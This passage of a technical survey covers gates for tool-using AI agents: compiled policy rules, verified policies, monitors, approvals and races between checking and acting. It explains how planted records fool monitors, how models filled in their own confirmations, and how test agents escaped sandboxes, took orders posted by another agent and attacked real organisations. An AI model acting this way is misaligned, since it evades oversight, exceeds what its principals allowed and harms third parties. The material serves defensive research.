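A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues found an example while developing NOMOS on a telecom policy, which required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS compiled this into a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

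The error was found with a replay test, which runs the compiled rules over recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate. The test counts how many calls the rules would have refused in conversations that the benchmark scored as successful. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the tool that resumes lines.

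The test flags a rule for a given tool only when the rule refuses at least 90% of calls to that tool, so a rule that blocks half of a tool's legitimate calls would pass. It also doesn't cover tools that never appear in the successful recordings. Dead rules pass too, because the test looks only for excessive refusals. Finding them by replay would require recorded attacks as well.

Two rules that each work alone can also block the agent when combined. Suppose the banking agent may read a customer's contact details only after the customer has entered a one-time code, and may send the code only after reading the contact details. Neither rule blocks the tool that satisfies it, so both pass RESOLVE, but the agent can never send a code. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules with this defect, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

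A program could find such loops from the table of which tools clear which conditions. It would start with the tools that no rule blocks, add every tool whose conditions those tools can clear, and repeat until there are no more to add. Any tool left over either depends on something other than the tools, such as an answer from the customer, or can never run. NOMOS doesn't include this check, but it would be easy to add.

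The rule sets that Yu and colleagues evaluated also contained errors of meaning. The basic-economy rule guards a tool that changes both cabins and flights, but the policy permits cabin changes even for basic economy. In a sample of refusals from successful conversations, all 15 refusals under this rule blocked cabin-only changes, at least four of which were permissible. The researchers' hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

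A travel rule made the more dangerous error of allowing an action that the policy prohibited. The policy let the agent create a calendar event only if the account holder had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule used a condition named `action_requested_by_user`, but the code behind it checks only whether the user asked for some change. One user had asked the agent to send an email, so the gate let an injected calendar event through. Another compilation of the same policy produced a stricter rule that would have blocked the event.

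### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues measured violations against their hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, because a gate scored by its own rules would automatically look perfect. The figures below are shares of the executed calls that changed something.

| Domain | Without gate | With gate | Without gate, lenient reading | With gate, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
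| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) | 13.6% | 5.3% |

Both policies require the customer's explicit "yes" before the agent changes anything, but if the agent announces three changes and the customer says yes once, it is unclear whether that covers all three. The main figures assume that it doesn't. Under the lenient reading, it does, and nearly half of the violations the airline agent commits without a gate no longer count. The gate helps a great deal under either reading.

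With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but still completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without the gate. That difference is not statistically significant, but the share of tasks it could complete in two, three or four repeated runs did rise significantly. In retail, task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference well within what chance would produce.

The retail figure for the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9% after an audit found that the hand-written rules missed some violations of two clauses, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for the same item. The compiler had produced no rule for either clause, and together they account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

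In that audit, a language model also checked 159 calls, and its results differed from those of the hand-written rules on 77. Of these differences, 43 were about how to read the confirmation clause, 30 were factual errors by the model, three were real misses by the rules, and one remained unresolved. So even a careful count of violations depends on how someone interprets the policy.

The enforced rules can also miss parts of the written policy. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. The gate doesn't enforce a clause that has no rule, and the omission won't appear in its log.

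### Rules from the policy or rules from the request

Yu and colleagues also compared their gate with Progent, which writes a new set of rules for each task from the customer's request. They ran both on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and the same 26-billion-parameter open model acted as the agent and wrote the rules.

| Gate | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
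|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the sixteen attacks that got past Progent came from two bill-paying tasks. The customer's request doesn't name the account to pay, so rules derived from the request can't specify it. NOMOS instead takes its rule from the bank's policy, which lets the agent pay only accounts that the customer named or that already appear in the transaction history. This rule blocks the attacker's account however the customer words the request.

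The gate also blocks the legitimate payment, because the real account number appears only in the bill and the gate treats it like the attacker's. A conservative gate should do this when there is no confirmation step, but it means that part of the 0% comes from tasks the agent could not do. The 0% also leaves out a few injected payments that went to payees already in the history.

NOMOS loses about 8 percentage points of legitimate work and Progent about 17. With only 16 different tasks, neither NOMOS's loss nor the difference between the two gates is statistically significant. The comparison is somewhat uneven. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, then revised it after seeing a confirmation clause interfere with legitimate tasks. They could test only Progent's automatic version, whose rules are presumably better when a stronger model writes them.

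### Does heavier verification close the gap?

Yu and colleagues argue that finding every structural defect in their two main compilations took no prover, no solver and no second model. VeriGuard, a system from Google, takes the heavier route. As Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe it, a language model writes the policy as a Python function *p*, together with a contract consisting of preconditions and postconditions. These are conditions on the program, unlike the preconditions in NOMOS, which are rules about tool calls. A verification program called Nagini then tries to prove

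{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post},

which means that if the conditions in *C*_pre hold before *p* runs, those in *C*_post hold afterwards. For the saved-payee gate, a postcondition could be that whenever the function returns "allow", the payee is on the list and the amount is at most £500. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again. Before this stage, VeriGuard puts questions about ambiguities in the request to the user, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available, and it also runs generated tests.

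Contracts are most useful when a rule involves a calculation. All three remaining airline violations under NOMOS concerned baggage charges, which depend on the cabin and the customer's membership level. To cover these charges, NOMOS would need a new condition, implemented in hand-written code that nobody has proved correct. With a contract, an engineer could state the right charge for each case and prove that the code computes it.

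The published results don't show what the proof adds. On Agent Security Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 51.9% to 0%. When Miculicich and colleagues added its stages one at a time, the rate fell to about 10% with the generated policy alone and reached 0% before they added the proof. An LLM judge with the same information also let no attacks through, but the agent completed 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard.

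In VeriGuard, a model derives the contract from the same text as the code, so the same misreading can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person confirming that the contract matches what they meant. A model also fills in the verified function's arguments at run time from the agent's inputs and outputs. If it misreads the payee, the function will approve the wrong payment while still satisfying its contract.

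Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, measured how often a verified policy is wrong. Their system first builds a formal target for each type of request, consisting of a floor *L*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling *U*, the most it may allow. A model then writes a policy in the Cedar language, and a solver checks that the set *P* of requests it allows satisfies

*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*.

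AutoCedar produced policies for 197 of 200 test cases with a known correct policy. All 197 passed their formal checks, but 19 differed from the correct policy. In all 19, the target that the policy was checked against was wrong, and in 17 it required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. AutoCedar still got 89% of the 200 cases right, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Real documents would probably be harder, because a model wrote the test requirements from structured specifications and they were more explicit than usual.

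One of their examples shows how such a target goes wrong. In the policy for an album-sharing app, band members may download tracks, and the next sentence "also" gives the producer permission. This could mean that the producer may download tracks too, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download them. A solver can work with either reading but can't choose between them. AutoCedar therefore has a reviewer approve each small piece of the target next to its source sentence. The reviewer can be a person or a model, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers.

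Checking whether rules preserve a policy's meaning requires comparing them with the source text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) presents a system in which a second model judges whether the generated Cedar rules match the original instructions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) measures how well a similar check works. Its system translates each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call compares that sentence with the source. Of 120 rules deliberately made too broad, such as by allowing access to a whole patient record instead of one identifier, structural checks found 11 and the back-translation check found 109.

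The system's real mistakes were harder to find. It translated 714 policy sentences and got 31 wrong. Back-translation and a few simple rule checks flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 mistranslated ones. Three of the five missed errors were dropped conditions, as in the bank handbook example. A rule without its condition stays close to the source's wording, so the error is easy to overlook. If the rule is a permission, the gate will allow too much.

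Conditions can also disappear after a correct translation. The enforcement software that Habib and colleagues used cannot evaluate conditions, and 98 of their 715 permissions had one. A plain export grants these permissions whether or not the condition is met. Habib and colleagues recommend a strict export that omits these permissions, so the software denies those requests unless the application checks the condition itself. A bank that did this would refuse payments to new payees until it had built the confirmation step.

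## Can an attacker change what the gate sees?

A gate can enforce the right rule and still allow a theft, because the result depends on the facts the gate reads. A payment gate may need to determine which accounts the customer has dealt with before, what a tool does, and whether anyone approved the call. An attacker who can change one of these facts doesn't need to find a flaw in the rule.

### Same calls, different history

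A legitimate payment and a hijacked one can consist of the same calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that also appears in the past transactions. In the hijacked run, the attacker's account number appears only in the text of an email. A gate needs the run's history to tell the two payments apart.

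Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that depend on a run's history by writing them in a temporal logic and running MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, over recorded runs. No agent was running during the test, so the results show which calls a gate would have flagged but not what an agent would have done next. The main set contains recordings of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 6,680 with an attack and 123 without. A second set, STAC, has 483 attacks built from chains of calls that mostly look harmless individually.

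Five general rules each required prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or controlling devices. Two narrower rules checked where a payee or an email address came from.

| Rule | Recordings | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
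| Five general rules | STAC | 71.8% | (no benign runs) |
| Any payment | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown account | AgentDojo, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Anything sent or shared | AgentDojo, office work | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown address | AgentDojo, office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The general rules flag so many benign runs because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The condition "somebody approved this earlier" is never true, so the monitor flags every payment, and a simple list of risky tools would do just as well.

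The payee rule makes real use of the history. In the notation of the earlier sections, it is

G ∀*p* (pay(*p*) → ONCE known(*p*)),

where known(*p*) means that account *p* appeared as a sender or recipient in the customer's account data. It reduced the number of flagged benign runs from 11 to 6 out of 25. That is a small sample, but across the recordings of all models the rule removed the flag from 75 of 700 benign banking runs. About a fifth of the successful banking attacks contained no call that the monitor recognised as a payment, so no payment rule could have flagged them.

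### A planted record

The payee rule is only as reliable as its test for whether a payee is "known". The first version of the test searched earlier messages for account numbers laid out like an entry in the bank's data. But those messages include text that strangers wrote, and a stranger can copy the layout.

Kekatos and colleagues added one such line, naming the attacker's account or address, to each run that the narrower rules had flagged. This removed 379 of 403 flags (94.0%) in banking and 201 of 203 (99.0%) in office work. Mentioning the account in ordinary prose had no effect, because the monitor did not read prose as a record.

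The gate misreads the history without any involvement from the language model, so even a model that resists every injection would not fix this failure. Under the two-run definition, the gate is not conservative, because the attacker's text turns a refusal into an approval.

An obvious repair is to accept records only from tool results. The office-work rule already had this restriction and still lost 99% of its flags, because the planted text also took the form of a tool result. The repair that worked ties each record to a question. An account counts as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent actually issued:

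known(*p*) ⟺ ONCE (lookup(*t*) ∧ X result(*t*, *p*))

Here *t* identifies the lookup, and X requires the answer to come at the next step. With this definition, the planted lines reversed none of the flags. The monitor still flagged the same number of attacks and benign runs, so the repair did not measurably worsen detection. This also means the weak and repaired versions look identical on recordings without an attacker.

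Kekatos and colleagues say the repair does not stop an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or one who controls the tool that answers it. In the test, the planted line answered no request, but the doctored electricity bill reaches the agent as the answer to a genuine request to read a file. A gate must therefore not treat reading a file or an inbox as an account lookup. It also has to read only the account field, not search the whole answer, because the text in Blue41's bank test was in the description of a genuine transaction.

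An attacker can also exploit a gate that counts senders as known accounts. Anyone who sends the customer a few pence appears in the genuine transaction history, so the gate should count only accounts that the customer has chosen to pay.

Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions. A contact counts as known only if it was saved before the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. The first condition would stop an agent from saving the attacker's account and then paying it as a known contact. None of the three has test results yet because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

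### What a tool really does

A rule about payments works only if the gate recognises a payment. The monitor in this study classified tools by words in their names, and it was right for 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools.

An early labeling mistake caused the monitor to miss many Slack attacks. It treated any tool with "ack" in its name, short for "acknowledge", as an approval. The word "Slack" contains those letters, so 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals. Each one switched off the general rules for the rest of its run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this, the share of successful Slack attacks that the monitor flagged rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The monitor also labeled transaction lookups as transactions, which added false alarms.

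Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside servers. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the project behind the standard stresses that these labels are only hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An untrusted server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so the project advises developers to base safety guarantees on deterministic controls.

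The standard assumes that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. This default matters because missing labels are common. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no labels.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired destructive tools from the official MCP registry with 25 open-source applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced human approval under default settings. If every application asked for approval unless the tool's label said it was read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases are destructive tools mislabeled as read-only or non-destructive.

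That 5.4% reflects mistakes, because the study assumes honest servers. A malicious server's operator would choose the reassuring label. The stricter default would also raise the share of pairs in which the user has to approve the call from 32.5% to 82.6% among tools that sounded destructive but weren't. A bank with a dozen tools can avoid both problems by having its own staff read the code and classify each tool.

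### What exactly was approved

An approval protects the customer only if it comes from outside the agent. Some tools take the confirmation as an argument that the model fills in. Yao and colleagues tested a deletion tool of this kind with five inexpensive models, using planted text that asked for an extra deletion. In one condition, where the planted text did not mention the confirmation argument, the models attempted the extra deletion in 169 runs. In 127 of those runs, they supplied the confirmation themselves and the deletion went through.

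*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a gate that checks the source of authority for each argument separately. Text an attacker could have written may serve as data, such as a quotation in a comment, but it can't mark an approval as given or choose a recipient. Trusted code can release a single value from such text for one field. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the path argument of a repair tool but not its approval argument. The gate refuses the call if a value's origin is unknown or the record of that origin is out of date.

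This gate considers why the agent chose a value as well as where the text came from. If a stranger's text persuades the agent to pick a tool from a trusted list, the gate still treats the choice as untrusted. Lookup-bound provenance is weaker here because it would let a doctored bill redirect the electricity payment to the customer's landlord, whose account is known. The data-flow systems described earlier can catch this if they record influence on the agent's choices as well as copied values. In 400 test episodes with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action getting through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks.

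Even a genuine approval may not cover the action that runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action the product carried out, for example because the approval screen left out some of a command's arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern the same product, so the advisories show that the problem is real but not how common it is.

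European payment rules offer a model for gates because they require the code that a payer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) checked whether agent software binds approvals as tightly. Of the eight mechanisms they could measure, three did, one partly did and four did not. A gate can bind an approval this tightly by storing the call that the customer approved and running the stored copy, whatever the agent submits afterwards.

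The gate must also take all its evidence from the same approval. Suppose a customer approves a payment on the basis of a plumber's first invoice. The plumber sends a corrected invoice, and the customer approves that one too but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force, although it refers to an outdated invoice. A gate that checks each fact separately asks

(∃*J*: in force(*J*)) ∧ (∃*J*: matches the current invoice(*J*)),

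and the answer is yes, because the first approval satisfies one half and the second approval satisfies the other. The gate should ask instead

∃*J*: in force(*J*) ∧ matches the current invoice(*J*),

and the answer is then no. Every record in this example is genuine, so checking signatures would not help. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proves in Lean that requiring one complete approval rules out this mix-up, provided the services that issue the records are honest and never reuse an approval's identifier. It demonstrates the mix-up only in constructed cases.

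### Facts that change before the action runs

Evidence can be correct when the gate checks it but wrong by the time the agent acts on it, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first paper to study this problem in language-model agents, using a benchmark of 66 tasks. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of executed runs with such a vulnerability only from 12% to 8%.

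According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, two popular toolkits, LangChain's approval component and OpenHands, run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the state it depended on. In 23 LangChain test runs, a relevant fact changed after the agent asked to update a support ticket but before the update ran. LangChain still applied all 28 updates. A gate that rechecked at the moment of writing blocked all 28.

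A common way to check again is to give each record a version number that goes up with every change. The gate saves the number when it reads the record, and the database rejects the write if the number has changed. This check misses a withdrawn approval when the approval is stored elsewhere, because the record's version stays the same. It also blocks actions that are still safe, because trivial changes raise the number too.

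Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often that happens. In one of their examples, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before the write, either the validation fails or someone updates an audit entry. Either change raises the version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

One study compared three guards on sixteen operations in a PostgreSQL database. The epoch guard blocks an operation if the system's global change counter has moved, and the version guard blocks it if the record's version has changed. The predicate guard ignores version numbers and checks as part of the write whether the listed safety conditions still hold.

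| | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Audit entry changes on the same record | refuses | refuses | allows |
| Share of 1,600 harmless changes that led to a refusal | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Unsafe writes when the listed conditions were complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted hazards that got through, out of five | 2 | 2 | 5 |

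The predicate guard looks best except in the last row, because it lets through any hazard its author forgot to list, such as an expired approval. The version guard stopped three of the five unlisted hazards because they changed the record. This is the same choice between denying and allowing by default, applied to changes instead of calls.

An attacker who can make trivial edits to a record can use the version guard to block legitimate work. With the predicate guard, an attacker can exploit any condition missing from the list. The version guard seems the better choice for a payee record that rarely changes, because it would seldom block a legitimate payment. Predicates suit records that change often, if the engineer can list all the conditions with some confidence.

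The version number is also evidence, so the gate has to record it. Zheng and colleagues found that 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the check used the version number the model wrote in its request, and none did when it used the number the software had recorded at the time of reading. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the record had since changed to the version the model guessed, so the check passed. This happened without an attacker, but an attacker who can influence the model's output could try to cause it.

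All three guards make their check part of the write. A separate check just before the write is much weaker against an attacker who can choose when to change a record, although ordinary testing may not reveal this. When other programs changed records at random moments, a separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately placed the change between the check and the write, 45.5% of all trials ended in an unsafe write. These were all the trials in which the change was harmful.

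Putting the check inside the write is harder when the relevant fact is in another table. One of the unlisted hazards was deleting a file just after another job had started to depend on it. Adding a search for such dependencies to the delete command stopped the deletion if the dependency was already recorded. If another program was still recording it, the deletion went through in all 100 trials. Making both programs take the same lock before they started fixed this, and increased the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The fix works only if every program that records dependencies takes the lock.

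These experiments used scripted changes and a fixed mix of harmful and harmless cases, so the percentages do not predict how often a real system would fail. How the guards rank is more informative, because it follows from what each one compares.

A lock doesn't help if the approval is in one company's system and the payment is in another's. In the PostgreSQL tests, checking permission in a separate service before the write led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of the trials with deliberately timed changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* describes how to limit this risk with a reservation, which the approval service issues for one exact action. The reservation is valid once and for a short time, and the payment service uses it up in the same step as the payment. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the payment can happen at most τ +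 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation.

A customer who withdraws the approval during that time is too late, so the lifetime should be as short as the network allows. A lifetime of 100 milliseconds was long enough for 96.75% of requests when the two services ran on separate cloud machines, with sixteen simultaneous requests for different targets.

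## Which harms can pass a gate that works correctly?

Suppose a bank has solved the problems described so far. Its rules match the written policy, its records are genuine and current, and a proof shows that the gate applies the rules correctly. An attacker can still cause harm with actions that the rules permit, or through routes that the gate doesn't cover.

### Permitted actions that nobody asked for

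When NOMOS guarded the AgentDojo banking agent, no money reached the attacker's account. But Yu and colleagues found that in 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment that only the planted text had asked for. The text requested a transfer to the attacker that mentioned the account number of a friend the customer had recently had pizza with. The agent garbled the instruction and usually paid the friend instead. The gate allowed the payment because the friend was in the customer's transaction history.

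These payments totalled only $710. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250. Of that, $40,000 left the account in four instalments during a task where the customer had only asked a question.

The attacker gained nothing from these mistakes, but an attacker already in the history, such as a former landlord, could exploit the same gap for profit.

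The gate was still conservative in these runs, since it would also have allowed a payment to the friend if the text had been clean. The planted text changed which of the permitted actions the agent took. NOMOS treats any payment to a known payee as one the customer requested, so a stricter rule would help. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that specific payment, but they have not tested this.

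In another case, the written policy was too loose. A travel agent running on Llama followed planted instructions to email the customer's passport and credit card numbers. The policy forbids sending such details to addresses the customer has not named, but the customer had named this address in the request, so even a perfect translation of the policy would have let the email through.

### Harm in the agent's reply

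LeanGuard checks tool calls but not what the agent writes to the user. In *LEANGUARD*'s customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did their harm through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the gate and 41.0% without it. In medicine, five types of direct attack, including attempts to change a diagnosis and to make the agent ignore an allergy, still succeeded 21.4% to 37.0% of the time. If a doctor acts on such a reply, the harmful action never passes through the gate.

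Some attacks only need the agent to say something. Of the five attacks that succeeded against NOMOS in the travel tests with its main model, four only required the agent to recommend a particular place. Yu and colleagues treat such attacks as out of scope because there is no tool call to refuse.

A reply can also cause an action when other software displays it. Dongol analyses EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email led the assistant to include an image in its answer. The image's web address contained the user's data, so the application sent that data out when it loaded the image. A gate that covers only the model's tool calls would miss this. Developers can require permission to load images and links, or remove them. Microsoft reportedly now strips embedded images and some kinds of link from incoming external content.

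### Tools with unpredictable effects

Unlike a payment tool, a command line runs whatever program the agent writes, and no algorithm can determine in general what an arbitrary program will do. LeanGuard therefore refuses command-line calls. In the attacks on DTap, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. Refusing these calls is safe for a customer-service agent, but a programming agent could hardly work without a command line.

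Tether, described earlier, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and inspects the result. *Kairos* (2026) also looks at effects instead of commands. It treats the agent as opaque and places the monitor at the boundary of the system, outside the agent's reach. Isolation alone is not enough, because it limits where the agent's effects can go but not how the agent uses the access it has. For instance, an isolated agent with permission to update one code repository can still put an attacker's change into it. *Kairos* does not cover harm done by the reply text alone either.

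Even writing a file can have effects that are hard to foresee. GitHub Copilot's agent mode used to ask the user before running commands but not before changing files in the project folder. One of those files held a setting that could turn off the confirmations. Dongol describes how text planted in a source file could get the agent to change that setting and then run a command without asking. The gate followed its own rules when it allowed the change that disabled it. Anderson's condition that a monitor be tamper-proof therefore has to cover every permitted action that could alter the gate or its settings. Since version 1.104 of the VS Code editor, the agent has had to ask before editing those settings.

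### Actions that never reach the gate

All the proofs discussed so far assume complete mediation. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems outside the test. No outside attacker had planted instructions, and the testers had switched off many of the usual safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents bypass gates in ordinary use, but they show how an assumption about mediation can be false.

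OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that worked on isolated virtual computers. The computers had no internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

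This was a failure of mediation because the restriction covered the agents' own connections but not the requests that the package service made for them. That made the service part of the trusted base. The agents also gained administrator access to the service, so the barrier was not tamper-proof either.

The agents had also turned the service into a message board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the post as authorisation. A gate that accepts approvals only from trusted records would have refused the action if the action had passed through it.

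OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It has since built network controls intended to stop one compromised service from opening a route to the internet on its own.

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

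Mediation failed here too, though the agents did not have to break through anything because the connection was open without either company's knowledge. One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another reached the same conclusion and continued. A gate is supposed to make the outcome the same whether or not the model decides to stop. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic later found another case, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed.

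By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off (*Incident Report*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), these attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

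AISI stressed in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that no model had escaped its test environment. The incident was a misuse of permitted access, like the payment to the friend. A flawless gate would have let the agents through if its rule allowed them to use the internet. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests.

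Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Monitoring would probably have shortened all three incidents, but preventing them would have required a search for other routes to the internet at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a narrower rule at AISI about what the agents could do online.

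### Comparing runs

The payment to the friend satisfied the rules, so a per-call theorem like LeanGuard's would hold in that run too. The problem appears only when we compare that run with one where the text was clean and the agent didn't make the payment.

The classical property that compares runs is noninterference. For secrets, it requires that two runs that differ only in their secret data look the same to an outside observer. The version for integrity requires that untrusted text has no effect on what the system does. If *T*(τ) is the list of trusted inputs in a run τ and *E*(τ) the list of its effects, such as payments, then for any two runs

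*T*(τ₁) = *T*(τ₂) ⟹ *E*(τ₁) = *E*(τ₂).

An agent that pays the amount on a bill violates this requirement by design. The usual remedy is to list exceptions, such as allowing the bill to determine the amount. Robustness properties then limit how an attacker can exploit these exceptions. For example, robust declassification requires that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches. But an agent's steps change with every request, so someone would have to write new exceptions for every task.

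Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* avoids this by using the reference agent introduced in the first section. It follows the same plan under the same gate, but its model reads untrusted text purely as data. Let *TE*(τ) be the list of a run's trusted inputs and effects in the order they occur, where the effects are the tool calls that the gate allows. Two runs are siblings if they have the same trusted inputs but different *TE* lists, which normally means that the attacker's text made the difference. The monitored agent has *relative integrity* if, for every run τ that has a sibling, the reference agent has a run τ̂ with

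*TE*(τ̂) = *TE*(τ).

The reference starts with the same memory and trusted inputs, but its untrusted text may differ. This means an attacker can make the agent do only what they could also have achieved with text that the agent merely read as data.

For the December bill, the clean and doctored runs could look like this:

| Bill | *TE* list |
|---|---|
| Clean | request; pay electricity company £120 |
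| Doctored | request; pay friend £100; pay electricity company £120 |

These runs are siblings. The plan contains one payment, so no bill can make the reference agent pay twice. Relative integrity therefore fails, even though the gate's rules permit both payments.

The order of the list matters too. Suppose the customer asks for a payment and later cancels the task. If the planted text makes the agent pay after the cancellation instead of before it, the inputs and the payment match the clean run, but a reference agent that respects the cancellation can't reproduce that order.

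An agent that always pays a stranger, whatever the bill contains, has relative integrity because the attacker has no influence on its behaviour. That behaviour is still harmful, but a per-call rule against paying strangers would catch it, so the two guarantees complement each other.

### Leaks and actions together

Relative integrity does not cover secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses *relative security* for these, which requires that any secret an attacker can learn from the agent could also be learned from the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent is an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that an ordinary meeting request would not. An injected instruction to include a password reset code violates relative security, because the reference agent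 never sends the code.

An agent can have both relative integrity and relative security and still be insecure. Dongol's example is a support desk where a language model checks whether a customer's email contains the right credentials. An attacker sends an email that persuades the model it has already done this check, and receives a customer's order details. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer would have got the same reply. Relative security holds because the reference also confirms whether an email contains the right credentials, so an attacker could learn the same facts from it by guessing. The agent is still insecure because the attacker can use the same email for every customer, which isn't possible with an honest email.

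*Relative robustness* closes this gap by requiring the same reference runs to account for both the leak and the actions. The support desk fails this test, but it would pass if the model only extracted the credentials from the email and ordinary code compared them with the record.

This weakness also occurs in real prompts. In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account with a prompt, Dongol found 43 defences that the same short input had defeated. These cases were selected from 77 working defences on which someone had tried that input.

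### Verdicts on known designs

Dongol proved or refuted the three properties for small models of common defences, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean:

| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | fails | fails | fails |
| Revoke risky tools at the first untrusted read | holds | holds | holds |
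| Revoke them only after that read | fails | fails | fails |
| Allow only listed arguments | holds | fails | fails |
| User approves the next use of a tool | fails | fails | fails |
| User approves the exact call | holds | holds | holds |
| A separate model without tools reads the untrusted text | fails | holds | fails |
| The same, with tags that stop secrets from being sent | holds | holds | holds |

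The analysis assumes that the model may obey any instruction, so marking text fails as a defense. Approving a tool also fails, because an injected call can use up the approval before the intended call is made. Approving the exact call works only if the attacker can't observe when each call happens.

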